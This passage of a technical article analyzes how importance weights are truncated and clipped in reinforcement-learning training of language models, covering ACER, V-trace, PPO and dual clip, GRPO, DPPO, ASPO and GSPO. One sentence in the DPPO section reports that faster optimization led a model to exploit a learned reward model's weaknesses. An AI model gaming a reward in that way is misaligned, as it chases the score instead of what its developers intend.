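Suppose $|f|$ is never larger than $B$. Truncation removes the excess $(w-\tau)_+$, which is $w-\tau$ for weights above the cap and zero for the rest. Hence

$$|\text{bias}|=\big|\mathbb{E}_\mu[(w-\tau)_+f]\big|\le B\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(w-\tau)_+].$$

For the variance, note that a capped weight is at most $\tau$ and also at most $w$, so its square is at most $\tau w$. Since the weights average one,

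$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[\min(w,\tau)^2]\le\tau\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[w]=\tau,$$

and the variance of the average is at most $B^2\tau/n$. This explains both of Ionides's conditions. The expected excess vanishes as the cap grows, and the variance vanishes if the cap grows more slowly than $n$.

The expected excess also equals $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[(1-\tau/w)_+]$, so it cannot exceed the probability that a response from the current policy has a weight above the cap. The bias is therefore large when the cap is below the weight of a typical current-policy response. The table illustrates this for the log-normal example from earlier sections, showing the error in estimating the average weight, whose true value is 1, from 512 responses with a cap of 23.

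| Tokens per response | Bias with the cap | Standard error with the cap | Standard error without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4,000 | −0.14 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | −0.55 | 0.10 | 4.0 |

At 1,000 tokens, the cap hardly matters. At 10,000 tokens, it reduces the root mean squared error from 4.0 to 0.56, but almost all the remaining error is bias. The average is stable from batch to batch but less than half the true value. With the square-root rule, reducing this bias to 5% would take about 30 million responses.

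### The best cap for a Pareto tail

Suppose the weights have a Pareto tail with shape $k$ between 1/2 and 1, so that $P(w>v)$ falls like $v^{-1/k}$. Integrating this probability gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[(w-\tau)_+]=\int_\tau^\infty P(w>v)\,dv\;\propto\;\tau^{1-1/k},$$

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[\min(w,\tau)^2]=2\int_0^\tau v\,P(w>v)\,dv\;\propto\;\tau^{2-1/k},$$

where the second proportionality holds for large caps. The squared bias is thus of order $\tau^{2-2/k}$ and the variance of order $\tau^{2-1/k}/n$. The two are of the same order when $\tau^{1/k}$ is proportional to $n$, so the best cap is of order $n^k$. The error then shrinks like $n^{k-1}$, the rate given earlier for Pareto smoothing.

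The best cap and the largest of $n$ weights are both of order $n^k$, so the best cap changes only a few weights. The best cap is higher when the tail is heavier, which Ionides calls "slightly strange". This happens because, with a heavy tail, so much of the total weight lies far above the cap that the bias falls only slowly as the cap rises.

In practice $k$ is unknown, and a cap of $\sqrt n$ is a compromise. If $k$ is below 1/2, this cap keeps the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate, which a lower cap can lose. If $k$ is above 1/2, it is lower than the best cap, so bias eventually dominates and the error shrinks like $n^{(1-1/k)/2}$. At $k=0.7$, halving the error then takes about 25 times as many samples, compared with ten times for a cap of order $n^k$.

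At realistic batch sizes, the best cap is only slightly more accurate than the square-root cap. In the earlier example with two exponential distributions, where $k=2/3$, the best cap for estimating the average weight from 512 samples is about 34. It gives a root mean squared error of 0.104, compared with 0.107 for the square-root cap. With a million samples, the error is 0.009 with the best cap for that sample size and 0.013 with the square-root cap.

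Liang, Jiang and Fu (2025), in *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling*, derive a cap for any weights with a finite moment of order $\alpha$, where $1<\alpha\le2$. Their cap is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{n\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^\alpha]}{\log(2/\delta)}\right)^{1/\alpha},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted probability of a larger error than the bound allows. The main benefit is protection against rare, very large errors. With a finite second moment, lowering $\delta$ from 5% to 0.1% takes 50 times as many samples under the bound for uncapped weights, but only about twice as many under the bound for capped ones. Liang and colleagues also prove that no generally valid bound for uncapped weights can have a better rate.

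However, the guarantee is useless for the longest responses in the example. With 512 responses of 10,000 tokens and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives a cap of about 1,800, and the bound allows an error of about $20B$, while guessing zero would be off by at most $B$.

### Estimating the cap from the batch

The cap can also depend on the observed weights. Ionides estimates the mean squared error at each possible cap and chooses the cap with the lowest estimate:

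$$\hat r(\tau)=\hat b(\tau)^2-\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}\big(\hat b(\tau)\big)+\hat V(\tau).$$

Here $\hat b$ is the change the cap causes in this batch's average, and $\hat V$ is the estimated variance of the capped average. The middle term corrects for the noise in $\hat b$, which would otherwise make the squared bias look too large.

This method can fail in a small batch with one extreme weight. The first two terms sum to an average of products of excess contributions from two different samples, so they cancel if only one weight exceeds the cap. For the earlier batch with 63 weights of 1 and one of 30, and a constant $f$, the estimated bias is therefore zero at any cap between 1 and 30. The method sets the cap to 1, which gives every response the same weight and removes the correction. *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) proposes another adaptive cap, with guarantees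 for finite samples.

### Simulations of plain, truncated and smoothed weights

Ionides tested the rules on a normal target distribution with standard deviation 1 and a sampling distribution with standard deviation 0.75, which gives $k=0.44$. The square-root cap and the estimated cap both came close to the lowest error any fixed cap could achieve. A cap of $n^{1/4}$ caused too much bias in large samples, and a cap of $n^{3/4}$ left too much variance.

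A second test estimated the probability of one month's reported cases in a model of cholera epidemics. The square-root and estimated caps again performed about as well as the best fixed cap. A cap of $n^{1/4}$, which is 10 for 10,000 samples, gave too much bias in large samples.

Vehtari and colleagues compared plain, truncated and Pareto smoothed weights in 1,000 simulations for each of several pairs of exponential distributions. Smoothing always had a lower error than plain weighting. Truncation was slightly better than smoothing at intermediate sample sizes when $k$ was about 0.5, where the square-root cap has exactly the right order. They found no other example in which truncation was better. At $k\approx0.66$, smoothing had less bias but slightly more variance than truncation.

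The two methods needed similar sample sizes for a given error until $k$ reached about 0.65. The error bars for truncated weights became too narrow once $k$ exceeded 0.5, because they reflect only the variance. An engineer could therefore see narrow error bars around an average whose error is mostly bias.

In tests with 16 dimensions, smoothing had the lowest error for every pair of distributions, and truncation sometimes made sudden large errors. These errors occurred because, when the weights are known only up to a constant factor, the cap is $\sqrt n$ times the average weight, so one enormous weight raises the cap. In a batch of 512 with 511 weights of 1 and one of a million, the average is about 1,950 and the cap about 44,000. Language-model training can avoid this problem because the true average is known to be 1, so the cap can be $\sqrt n$.

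### Constant caps

With a constant cap, the average converges to $\mathbb{E}_\mu[\min(w,\tau)f]$ instead of the true value. In the earlier example with two responses, the rewarded one has a 20% chance under the behavior policy and a weight of 2.5. A cap of 2 gives an expected reward of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 instead of the correct 0.5, and more samples do not remove this error. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025), which also raises very small weights to a minimum, shows that the bias vanishes if the minimum tends to zero and the cap grows without limit.

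Language-model training commonly uses constant caps such as 2 or 8. Even the square-root cap is constant in most training runs, because the batch size does not change. With 512 responses per step, it is about 23 at every step.

The best cap for one batch may therefore be too low for a whole run. In the exponential example, a cap of 23 gives a bias of 0.08 and a standard error of 0.07 in each batch of 512. Averaging 1,000 such batches reduces the standard error to 0.002 but leaves the bias at 0.08. The best cap for all 512,000 samples would be about 3,400. A training run does not average its batches, because the policy changes after each one, but noise in successive updates still partly cancels, while a consistent bias does not.

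A biased gradient can still improve the model. Let $g$ be the true gradient and $b$ the bias. The expected update $g+b$ points uphill whenever $b$ is shorter than $g$, because

$$(g+b)\cdot g\ge\|g\|^2-\|b\|\,\|g\|>0.$$

If the cap mainly shortens the gradient without changing its direction, a higher learning rate compensates. Ionides similarly notes that when a statistical model is fitted to find the best parameters, a bias that barely changes with the parameters does little harm, because it hardly moves the maximum.

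*Distilling Importance Sampling for Likelihood Free Inference* (2019) gives two heuristic reasons for using capped weights in gradient steps. The truncated gradient probably still points in a direction that improves the objective, and near the optimum the weights rarely reach the cap, so the bias almost disappears. The second reason relies on the paper's method, which trains the sampling distribution to match the target. In preference training, staleness and engine mismatch can keep the weights uneven even when the policy is near its optimum. The true gradient is small there, so a moderate bias can exceed it.

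It is possible to write down the objective that a constant cap optimizes. If the behavior policy and the advantages stay fixed, the capped update is the exact gradient of $\mathbb{E}_\mu[\psi(w)A]$, where

$$\psi(w)=\begin{cases}w,&w\le\tau,\\ \tau+\tau\log(w/\tau),&w>\tau.\end{cases}$$

Below the cap, this is the ordinary importance-weighted objective. Above it, the gain from making a good response more probable is only logarithmic, and so is the loss from making a bad response more probable. If a response has become 30 times more probable and has a negative advantage, a cap of 8 reduces the correction to about a quarter of its untruncated size. Truncation is therefore less safe when the responses with large weights are ones the model should unlearn.

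### ACER's bias correction

Wang, Bapst and colleagues (2016), in *Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay*, introduced ACER, an algorithm that learns from stored experience and adds back the part that truncation removes. It splits each weight into $\min(w,\tau)+(w-\tau)_+$ and rewrites the second part as an average over the current policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[wf]=\mathbb{E}_\mu[\min(w,\tau)f]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\!\left[\left(1-\frac{\tau}{w}\right)_{\!+}f\right].$$

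The weight is at most $\tau$ in the first term and below 1 in the second, so neither weight can become extreme. In the two-response example with a cap of 2, the first term is 0.4. The current policy produces the rewarded response half the time, and its correction weight is 1 − 2/2.5 = 0.2, so the second term is 0.1. The two terms add up to 0.5, the correct value.

The second term concerns actions the current policy would take, but the stored data contain only the behavior policy's actions. ACER therefore estimates this term with a critic, a network that predicts the future reward of each possible action. The correction removes the truncation bias only if these predictions are right. Otherwise, it replaces some of that bias with the critic's error.

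ACER applies the correction to each action's importance ratio. Wang and colleagues warn that capping the product of the ratios over a whole sequence limits the variance but can cause significant bias. On 57 Atari games, ACER nearly matched the best method for learning from stored experience, although that result also depends on several other innovations.

For a language model, the action is the next token, and its value is the expected reward after adding that token to the text. PPO's baseline network could estimate this value with one extra evaluation for every candidate token whose ratio exceeds the cap. GRPO has no baseline network, so it would need either to add one or to sample fresh responses from the current policy, and importance sampling is meant to make that sampling unnecessary.

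### V-trace and its two caps

In IMPALA, a system for training game-playing agents, many copies of the policy play while a central learner updates the parameters. It processed 250,000 frames per second, more than 30 times as many as an earlier method on a single machine, but the playing copies could lag several updates behind. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, corrected for this with V-trace, which estimates the value $V(x)$, the expected future reward in situation $x$. The estimate from a sequence of $m$ actions is

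$$v_s=V(x_s)+\sum_{t=s}^{s+m-1}\gamma^{t-s}\left(\prod_{i=s}^{t-1}c_i\right)\rho_t\big(r_t+\gamma V(x_{t+1})-V(x_t)\big).$$

The expression in the last parentheses is the prediction error at step $t$, which compares the old value with the reward $r_t$ plus the value of the next situation. The factor $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Both $\rho_t$ and $c_i$ are action ratios, capped separately at $\bar\rho$ and $\bar c$.

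The cap $\bar\rho$ determines which policy V-trace evaluates. If the system can store a separate value for every situation, the estimates converge to the value of the policy

$$\pi_{\bar\rho}(a|x)=\frac{\min(\bar\rho\,\mu(a|x),\,\pi(a|x))}{\sum_b\min(\bar\rho\,\mu(b|x),\,\pi(b|x))}.$$

This policy lies between the behavior policy and the current one. In the two-response example with $\bar\rho=2$, it chooses the rewarded response 44% of the time, compared with 20% under the behavior policy and 50% under the current policy. A constant cap gives the correct answer for a policy slightly different from the current one. V-trace also multiplies the policy gradient by $\rho_t$, and Espeholt and colleagues expect this to work well for the current policy if $\bar\rho$ is large enough.

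The cap $\bar c$ affects only the speed of learning. The product of the $c_i$ controls how strongly a prediction error changes the values of earlier situations. A low cap keeps this product from growing very large, but on long responses it can also bring the product close to zero. Suppose $\bar c=1$ and the token log ratios have a standard deviation of 0.03, as before. Ratios above 1 then count as 1, while ratios below 1 still shrink the product, which typically falls to about 0.3 after 100 tokens and to five millionths after 1,000. A reward at the end of a long response would have almost no direct effect on the values near the beginning, and would influence them only over many rounds of updates.

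### Assumptions that training violates

The consistency results for truncated averages assume independent samples, a fixed behavior policy, a fixed target and correct weights. Liang and colleagues explicitly consider data that already exist and a target chosen separately. In the 2017 version of their paper, Vehtari and colleagues also focus on a fixed sampling distribution, though they expect their method to be useful in adaptive schemes.

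Responses to the same prompt share a baseline, so their contributions to the gradient are not independent. Ionides encountered a similar problem in the cholera model, where sampling proceeded in linked steps. The estimated cap did not directly apply there, so Ionides used the square-root cap at each step. The bound $B$ can also be large, because the gradient of a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and its maximum norm can grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

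Reusing a batch breaks the assumption that the target policy is chosen independently of the samples. Suppose the behavior policy chooses uniformly among 1,000 responses, and a batch contains ten different ones, all with positive advantages. If the first update makes each of them 50% more probable, every weight in the batch becomes 1.5, although the expected weight in a fresh batch is still 1. The update depended on these particular responses, so their weights are no longer representative of a random sample. When some advantages are negative, the average weight may stay near 1, but the weights are correlated with the advantages.

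Truncation cannot correct wrong weights either. If the denominator is wrong, a response whose true weight is 50 may be given a weight of 1, which is too low for the cap to affect.

Finally, the theory bounds only the error of a single average, but in training each capped update changes the policy that produces later responses. The bias from capping therefore affects both the current gradient and the data used to compute future gradients.

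## PPO's ratio clipping

Proximal Policy Optimization also restricts extreme ratios, but its main purpose is to stop a single batch from changing the policy too much. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several gradient steps on the same batch, which often led to destructively large updates. An earlier algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization, allowed only policies whose KL divergence from the old policy stayed below a limit. Researchers call this set of allowed policies the trust region. Enforcing the limit exactly was complicated, so PPO builds a rough version of it into the objective:

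$$L=\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\min\big(r\,A,\;\mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)\Big].$$

Here $r$ is the token ratio, $A$ is the advantage, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range $[1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon]$ with the nearest bound. With the common choice $\varepsilon=0.2$, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

### The four cases

Inside the clipping range the two terms are equal, and the gradient of $rA$ is $r\,A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the ordinary importance-weighted gradient of a token. Outside the range the clipped term is constant, so the gradient is zero whenever the clipped term is the smaller of the two. The sign of the advantage determines on which side of the range this happens.

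| Advantage | Ratio | Weight on the token's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | above 1 | $r$ up to 1.2, then zero |
| Positive | below 1 | $r$, always between 0 and 1 |
| Negative | below 1 | $r$ down to 0.8, then zero |
| Negative | above 1 | $r$, without an upper limit |

If the ratio is 1.5 and the advantage is +1, the minimum of 1.5 and 1.2 is 1.2, which doesn't depend on the policy, so the gradient is zero. If the advantage is −1, the minimum of −1.5 and −1.2 is −1.5, which still depends on the policy, so the gradient remains. PPO therefore removes a gradient only if the policy has already moved far enough in the direction the advantage favors, and the gradient can still move the policy back if it has gone the wrong way.

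### Large ratios with negative advantages

*All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) identifies the last row of the table as the only one of the four cases with no bound on the ratio. Suppose the behavior policy gave a token a probability of 0.01, the current policy gives it 0.5, and the response has a negative advantage. The ratio is then 50, and the token's gradient enters the update with that weight. This can happen when updates on other responses have made the token more probable, or when the sampler is stale.

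Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, met the problem while training a program to play the video game Honor of Kings. Their training data came from many versions of the policy, some very different from the current one. For negative advantages they added a second bound, known as dual clip:

$$\max\Big(\min\big(r\,A,\;\mathrm{clip}(r,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),\;c\,A\Big),\qquad c=3.$$

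Once the ratio exceeds 3, this expression stays at $3A$, so the token's weight in the gradient drops from 2.9 at a ratio of 2.9 to zero at a ratio of 3.1. Dual clip prevents one token from dominating the update, but it also removes the correction for tokens that have become far too probable. The program won 2,096 of 2,100 public matches, but Ye and colleagues did not report a comparison without dual clip.

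The same gap affects language models. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on a reasoning model trained on computers around the world, describes spikes in the loss and gradient that led to collapse, particularly in larger models. The developers traced much of the instability to large ratios combined with negative advantages and added a similar upper bound. The training library verl offers dual clip with a default bound of 3.

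### Clipping compared with truncation

The table compares the weight that each method gives to a token's gradient.

| Token ratio | Truncation at 2 | PPO, positive advantage | PPO, negative advantage | Dual clip, negative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 50 | 2 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Truncation keeps every sample, whatever the sign of its advantage. PPO's clipping removes a sample's gradient when the advantage is positive and the ratio is above the clipping range, or when the advantage is negative and the ratio is below it. *EPIC* (2026) says the two methods differ because truncation aims to reduce variance, while PPO's clipping aims to prevent excessively large policy updates.

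If we treat each response in the earlier two-response example as one token, the unrewarded response has a ratio of 0.625 and the rewarded one 2.5. With the average reward of 0.2 as the baseline, their advantages are −0.2 and +0.8, so PPO clips both ratios and the update is zero. Zero is a bad estimate of the gradient, because the current policy still writes the unrewarded response half the time, but it is a sensible limit on the step, because the policy has already changed a great deal based on this batch. A larger batch would not improve the estimate, since the clipping range stays fixed, while the theory of truncation recommends a cap that grows with the sample size.

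Clipping also doesn't strictly limit the ratio. It removes a token's own gradient, but all tokens share the model's parameters, so gradients from other tokens can keep pushing that token's ratio further out of range. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) cites earlier studies in which PPO failed to keep ratios within the range. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that clipping changes nothing while every ratio equals 1, so it doesn't limit the first step on a new batch. Only the learning rate and other settings control the size of that step.

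### GRPO's version

Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, applies PPO's clipping to advantages computed from $G$ responses to the same prompt:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^G\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL},\qquad A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}.$$

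The last term of $J$ is the penalty for moving away from the reference model. For the four scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 from the first section, the advantages are 1.57, 0, −0.39 and −1.18. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so only one bound applies to all of them. Tokens in the best response lose their gradient when their ratio is above 1.2, and tokens in the worst response lose it when their ratio is below 0.8.

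*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) simplifies the objective, without the penalty, for the case where responses are graded only as right or wrong. For each prompt, the objective is then the standard deviation of the rewards times the difference between the average clipped ratio of right responses and that of wrong ones. If half of eight responses are right, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the objective can't exceed 0.5 × (1.2 − 0.8) = 0.2. It has no comparable lower limit. If one wrong response has a ratio of 50 and all other ratios are 1, the objective is about −6.

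### Clip fraction and approximate KL

Most training code reports the clip fraction and the approximate KL. The clip fraction is the share of tokens whose ratio lies outside the clipping range. The approximate KL is the average of $-\log r$. When the behavior policy $\mu$ supplies the ratio's denominator, this average estimates $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi_\theta)$, the divergence of the current policy from the behavior policy. The example code for RLHF in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes both metrics this way.

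The name "clip fraction" can mislead, because a token counted as clipped may still contribute a gradient. The textbook's formula ignores the sign of the advantage, so it counts a token with a ratio of 50 and a negative advantage as clipped, although its gradient passes at full strength. RLinf's *Training Metrics*, the documentation for another training library, defines the clip fraction as the share of updates with a clipped ratio, which doesn't make clear whether the gradient was removed. To count only zeroed gradients, the code has to check the sign of the advantage as well as the ratio.

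Two invented batches of 1,000 tokens show why neither summary measures the variance of the weights:

| Token ratios | Clip fraction | Approximate KL | ESS fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 equal to 1, one equal to 50 | 0.1% | −0.004 | 0.31 |
| Half equal to 1.25, half equal to 0.75 | 100% | 0.03 | 0.94 |

In the first batch, one token contributes 71% of the sum of squared weights, yet both summaries look excellent. The approximate KL is slightly negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be. In the second batch, every ratio is outside the clipping range, but the weights are nearly equal.

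The approximate KL indicates the variance of the ratios when all of them are close to 1, because the variance is then about twice the KL divergence. In the second batch, the variance is 0.0625 and the KL is 0.032. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses this local relationship to replace clipping with a penalty on the variance. The relationship fails when a few ratios are extreme, because the variance depends on the square of each ratio while the KL depends on its logarithm. For a ratio of 50, the square is 2,500 and the logarithm is 3.9.

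Some libraries also log the average ratio. In the logging guide for its training library TRL, Hugging Face recommends that this average stay around 1.0. The first batch's average of 1.05 looks harmless, even though its weights are very uneven.

The variance of the update also depends on the advantages and the gradient norms, which none of these summaries include. Training can be efficient even when the clip fraction is high. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) reports faster learning than GRPO with a method that clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. Because the summaries are averages over tokens, they do not show the spread of the sequence weights. In the earlier log-normal example, practically no token ratio falls outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, even when the responses are so long that the ESS fraction of their sequence weights is close to zero.

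### Heavy-tailed gradients in simulated robots

Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, measured PPO's gradients directly on eight simulated robot tasks. Their main measure was the kurtosis of the gradient lengths, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. They reported its fourth root, which is about 1.31 for a normal distribution and higher for heavier tails.

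At the first step on each batch, where every ratio is 1, the gradients' tails grew heavier as training progressed. The advantages, particularly the negative ones, caused this growth, since the gradients had light tails once divided by the advantages. Gradients can therefore be heavy-tailed even when the clip fraction and KL are exactly zero.

Garg and colleagues then ran PPO without clipping for repeated steps on a fixed batch and tracked the gradients. As the current policy moved away from the behavior policy, the tails of the policy gradients and of the ratios grew together. When they divided the gradients by the ratios, this growth disappeared, which suggests that the ratios caused it. The effect was strongest early in training and weaker once the robots performed well.

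Increasing the number of passes over each batch from 10 to 20 and 30 made the ratios more heavy-tailed. Rewards fell and training became unstable. The KL divergence stayed within a normal trust region, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the problem.

Adding PPO's clipping rules back into the calculation made the tails less heavy. Garg and colleagues concluded that clipping works mainly by offsetting heavy tails, and tested this by replacing clipping with a robust average of the gradients. They split each batch into blocks, averaged the gradients within each block, and took the geometric median of the block averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. This method came close to ordinary PPO's performance on seven of the eight tasks.

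The mechanism applies to language models better than the measurements do. The robots' policies draw actions from normal distributions, and if the new policy's standard deviation is just 10% larger than the old one's, the ratios have a power-law tail with $k=0.17$. Token ratios are bounded. The kurtosis of $n$ values is always below $n$, even if the true fourth moment is infinite, so kurtosis is also less reliable than it looks.

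### The ratio as a measure of policy change

For language models, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, put more weight on limiting the step than on reducing variance. They object to how PPO measures the step. A natural measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all token probabilities. It satisfies

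$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\mu,\pi_\theta)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_\mu|r-1|,$$

so PPO's test of whether $|r-1|$ exceeds 0.2 estimates an average over the vocabulary from a single sampled token.

This estimate is noisy and depends strongly on the token's original probability. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100, although only about 1% of the probability mass has moved. PPO removes this token's gradient if the advantage is positive. If another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, 19% of the mass has moved, but the ratio is 0.808, just inside the clipping range, so PPO keeps the gradient even if the advantage is negative.

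Their alternative, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), deletes a gradient when the sampled token's probability has moved by more than a threshold $\delta$ in the direction the advantage favors. With $\delta=0.15$, it keeps the rare token's gradient and deletes the common token's. With $\delta=0.2$, the value in most of the larger experiments, it keeps both. These thresholds come from practice rather than theory. Qi and colleagues prove that a policy's improvement can fall short of what the token-level objective predicts by at most four times the maximum reward times the expected sum of the total variation distances over the response. For 10,000 tokens with an average distance of 0.001, that bound is 40 times the maximum reward, but the expected rewards of any two policies can differ by at most twice the maximum reward.

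Qi and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach a perfect score. Token-level importance weighting without a trust region collapsed. Truncating the weights at 3 reduced their variance but did not prevent the collapse. A PPO-style method also collapsed when its clipping ratio used the training engine's recomputed probabilities in the denominator. DPPO remained stable, but it also collapsed when its reference was switched to the recomputed probabilities.

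To find the cause, they started from the unclipped method and removed only the gradients of tokens with negative advantages whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilized training, although such tokens made up at most 0.5% of the updates. Raising the threshold to 0.8 did not prevent collapse. The result supports PPO more than the critique suggests, because PPO with the same denominator would also have removed those gradients. When a probability has fallen by 0.5 or more, the ratio is at most 0.5, which is low enough for PPO to clip.

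The evidence that clipping slows learning is more specific to PPO. When Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO, the clipped tokens mostly had probabilities below about 0.15. Removing both bounds for tokens below 0.1 made learning noticeably faster. Removing only the lower bound helped at first, but the responses later lost variety and performance dropped. They also describe the tokens that GRPO clipped most often in another model, such as numbers, "Wait" and "Since", as important for reasoning. Their list is weak evidence because it gives raw counts and includes "the" and the comma, which are common in any text.

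Two comparisons used learned reward models, as in preference training. In one run on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, DPPO reached a reward of 51.3 after 150 steps, compared with 36.7 for GRPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an outside test of open-ended responses, its length-corrected win rate was 80.9%, compared with 77.1% for GRPO and 59.4% before training. Later versions of the model earned higher rewards but did worse on AlpacaEval, so faster optimization also led the model to exploit the reward model's weaknesses sooner.

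### The weights of the surviving tokens

*When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) instead criticizes the weights of the unclipped tokens. Because GRPO gives all tokens in a response the same advantage, their weights differ only through the ratios. In a response with a positive advantage, a token whose probability has already risen receives a larger weight than one whose probability has fallen. A token that has dropped from 0.9 to 0.1 has a weight of only 1/9, even though training should make it more probable. Wang and colleagues argue that this reinforces tokens the model already favors and makes its responses repetitive.

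They first trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO while setting every weight to 1. Final accuracy was about the same as with ordinary GRPO, and the responses lost variety more slowly. In a second test, they gave every token in a good response that response's average ratio, and this worked better than ordinary GRPO.

Their method, Asymmetric Importance Sampling Policy Optimization (ASPO), uses $1/r$ as the weight for tokens with positive advantages. The token with a ratio of 1/9 would have a weight of 9, so ASPO also caps large weights while keeping those tokens' gradients. It retains PPO's usual clipping. On Qwen3-4B, average accuracy across six mathematics tests was 61.6% with GRPO and 65.0% with ASPO. On the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, it was 68.8% with GRPO and 71.8% with ASPO.

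These gains do not show that the original ratios are wrong as importance weights. A shared advantage is a noisy estimate of how good each token was, but the ratio still corrects for how often the current policy would choose that token. A weight of 1/9 is right for estimating the current gradient because the policy now rarely produces the token. ASPO no longer estimates that gradient, but it helps tokens that have lost probability recover faster. The average ratio in the paper's GRPO run was only about 1.0004, so most weights were probably close to 1, and the effect must come from small differences that accumulate or from a minority of tokens.

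### Nearly fresh data

Clipping needs only the two probabilities that the code already computes for the ratio, and it takes a few lines to implement. *BandPO* (2026) describes clipping as the dominant approach in language-model post-training. The original tests used seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO with $\varepsilon=0.2$ averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, mainly because one robot did much worse than random.

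PPO rarely clips when its data is nearly fresh. *Back to Basics* (2024), a study of RLHF, found that PPO clipped the loss less than 5% of the time on average, and that removing clipping either slightly improved performance or had no effect. Clipping is more useful when engineers take several steps on each batch, because the ratios start at 1 and leave the clipping range only as the policy learns from that batch.

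With a stale sampler, many ratios can be outside the clipping range before the first step on a batch. Clipping then removes gradients because of earlier updates, even if the current batch has not yet changed the policy. Using the trainer's probabilities from just before the batch as the denominator avoids this, but the ratio then leaves out the earlier drift, as in the failed Countdown run.

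## GSPO's sequence-level ratio

PPO and GRPO compute a separate ratio for every token, even when the reward applies to the whole response. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in 2025, computes one ratio per response and clips whole responses. GSPO gets this ratio by adjusting the sequence weight for length, which removes nearly all of the importance-sampling correction. The adjusted ratio measures the average policy drift per token.

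### The ratio and its gradient

For a response of $|y|$ tokens with token ratios $r_t$ and sequence weight $w$, GSPO's ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s(y)=w(y)^{1/|y|}=\exp\left(\frac1{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log r_t\right).$$

In the first section's three-token example, the ratios are 1.2, 1.5 and 0.9. The sequence weight is 1.62, and $s$ is its cube root, 1.17. The objective applies PPO's clipping rule to $s$ and uses GRPO's advantages:

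$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^G\min\big(s_iA_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(s_i,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)\right].$$

An unclipped response contributes the gradient

$$s_i\,A_i\,\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}).$$

GRPO weights the three tokens by 1.2, 1.5 and 0.9, whereas GSPO weights each by 1.17. When every ratio equals 1, the two algorithms have the same gradient, so they differ only once the policy has moved.

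A variant called GSPO-token allows a different advantage for each token, which is useful when a model acts over several turns. *Glasseek* (2026), a training recipe for search agents, bases its objective on GSPO.

### The case against token ratios

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* argues that the unit of optimization should match the unit of reward, which is the whole response. It also objects that each token ratio uses only a single sample from the next-token distribution. The resulting noise accumulates over long responses, and clipping makes it worse. The Qwen team found that they often could not recover a GRPO run after it collapsed, even by returning to an earlier checkpoint and retuning the settings.

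The objection that a token ratio rests on a single sample is weak, because a response is also a single sample from its distribution, and training averages over many tokens and responses. A better objection is that a token ratio corrects only for the choice of that token and ignores the rest of the response. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (Mao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two responses that begin identically. One is right and has an advantage of +0.5, and the other is wrong and has an advantage of −0.5. If the current policy favors the right continuation, the shared opening has become more valuable, and the update should make it more probable. But the opening's token ratios are the same in both responses, so its two contributions to the update cancel.

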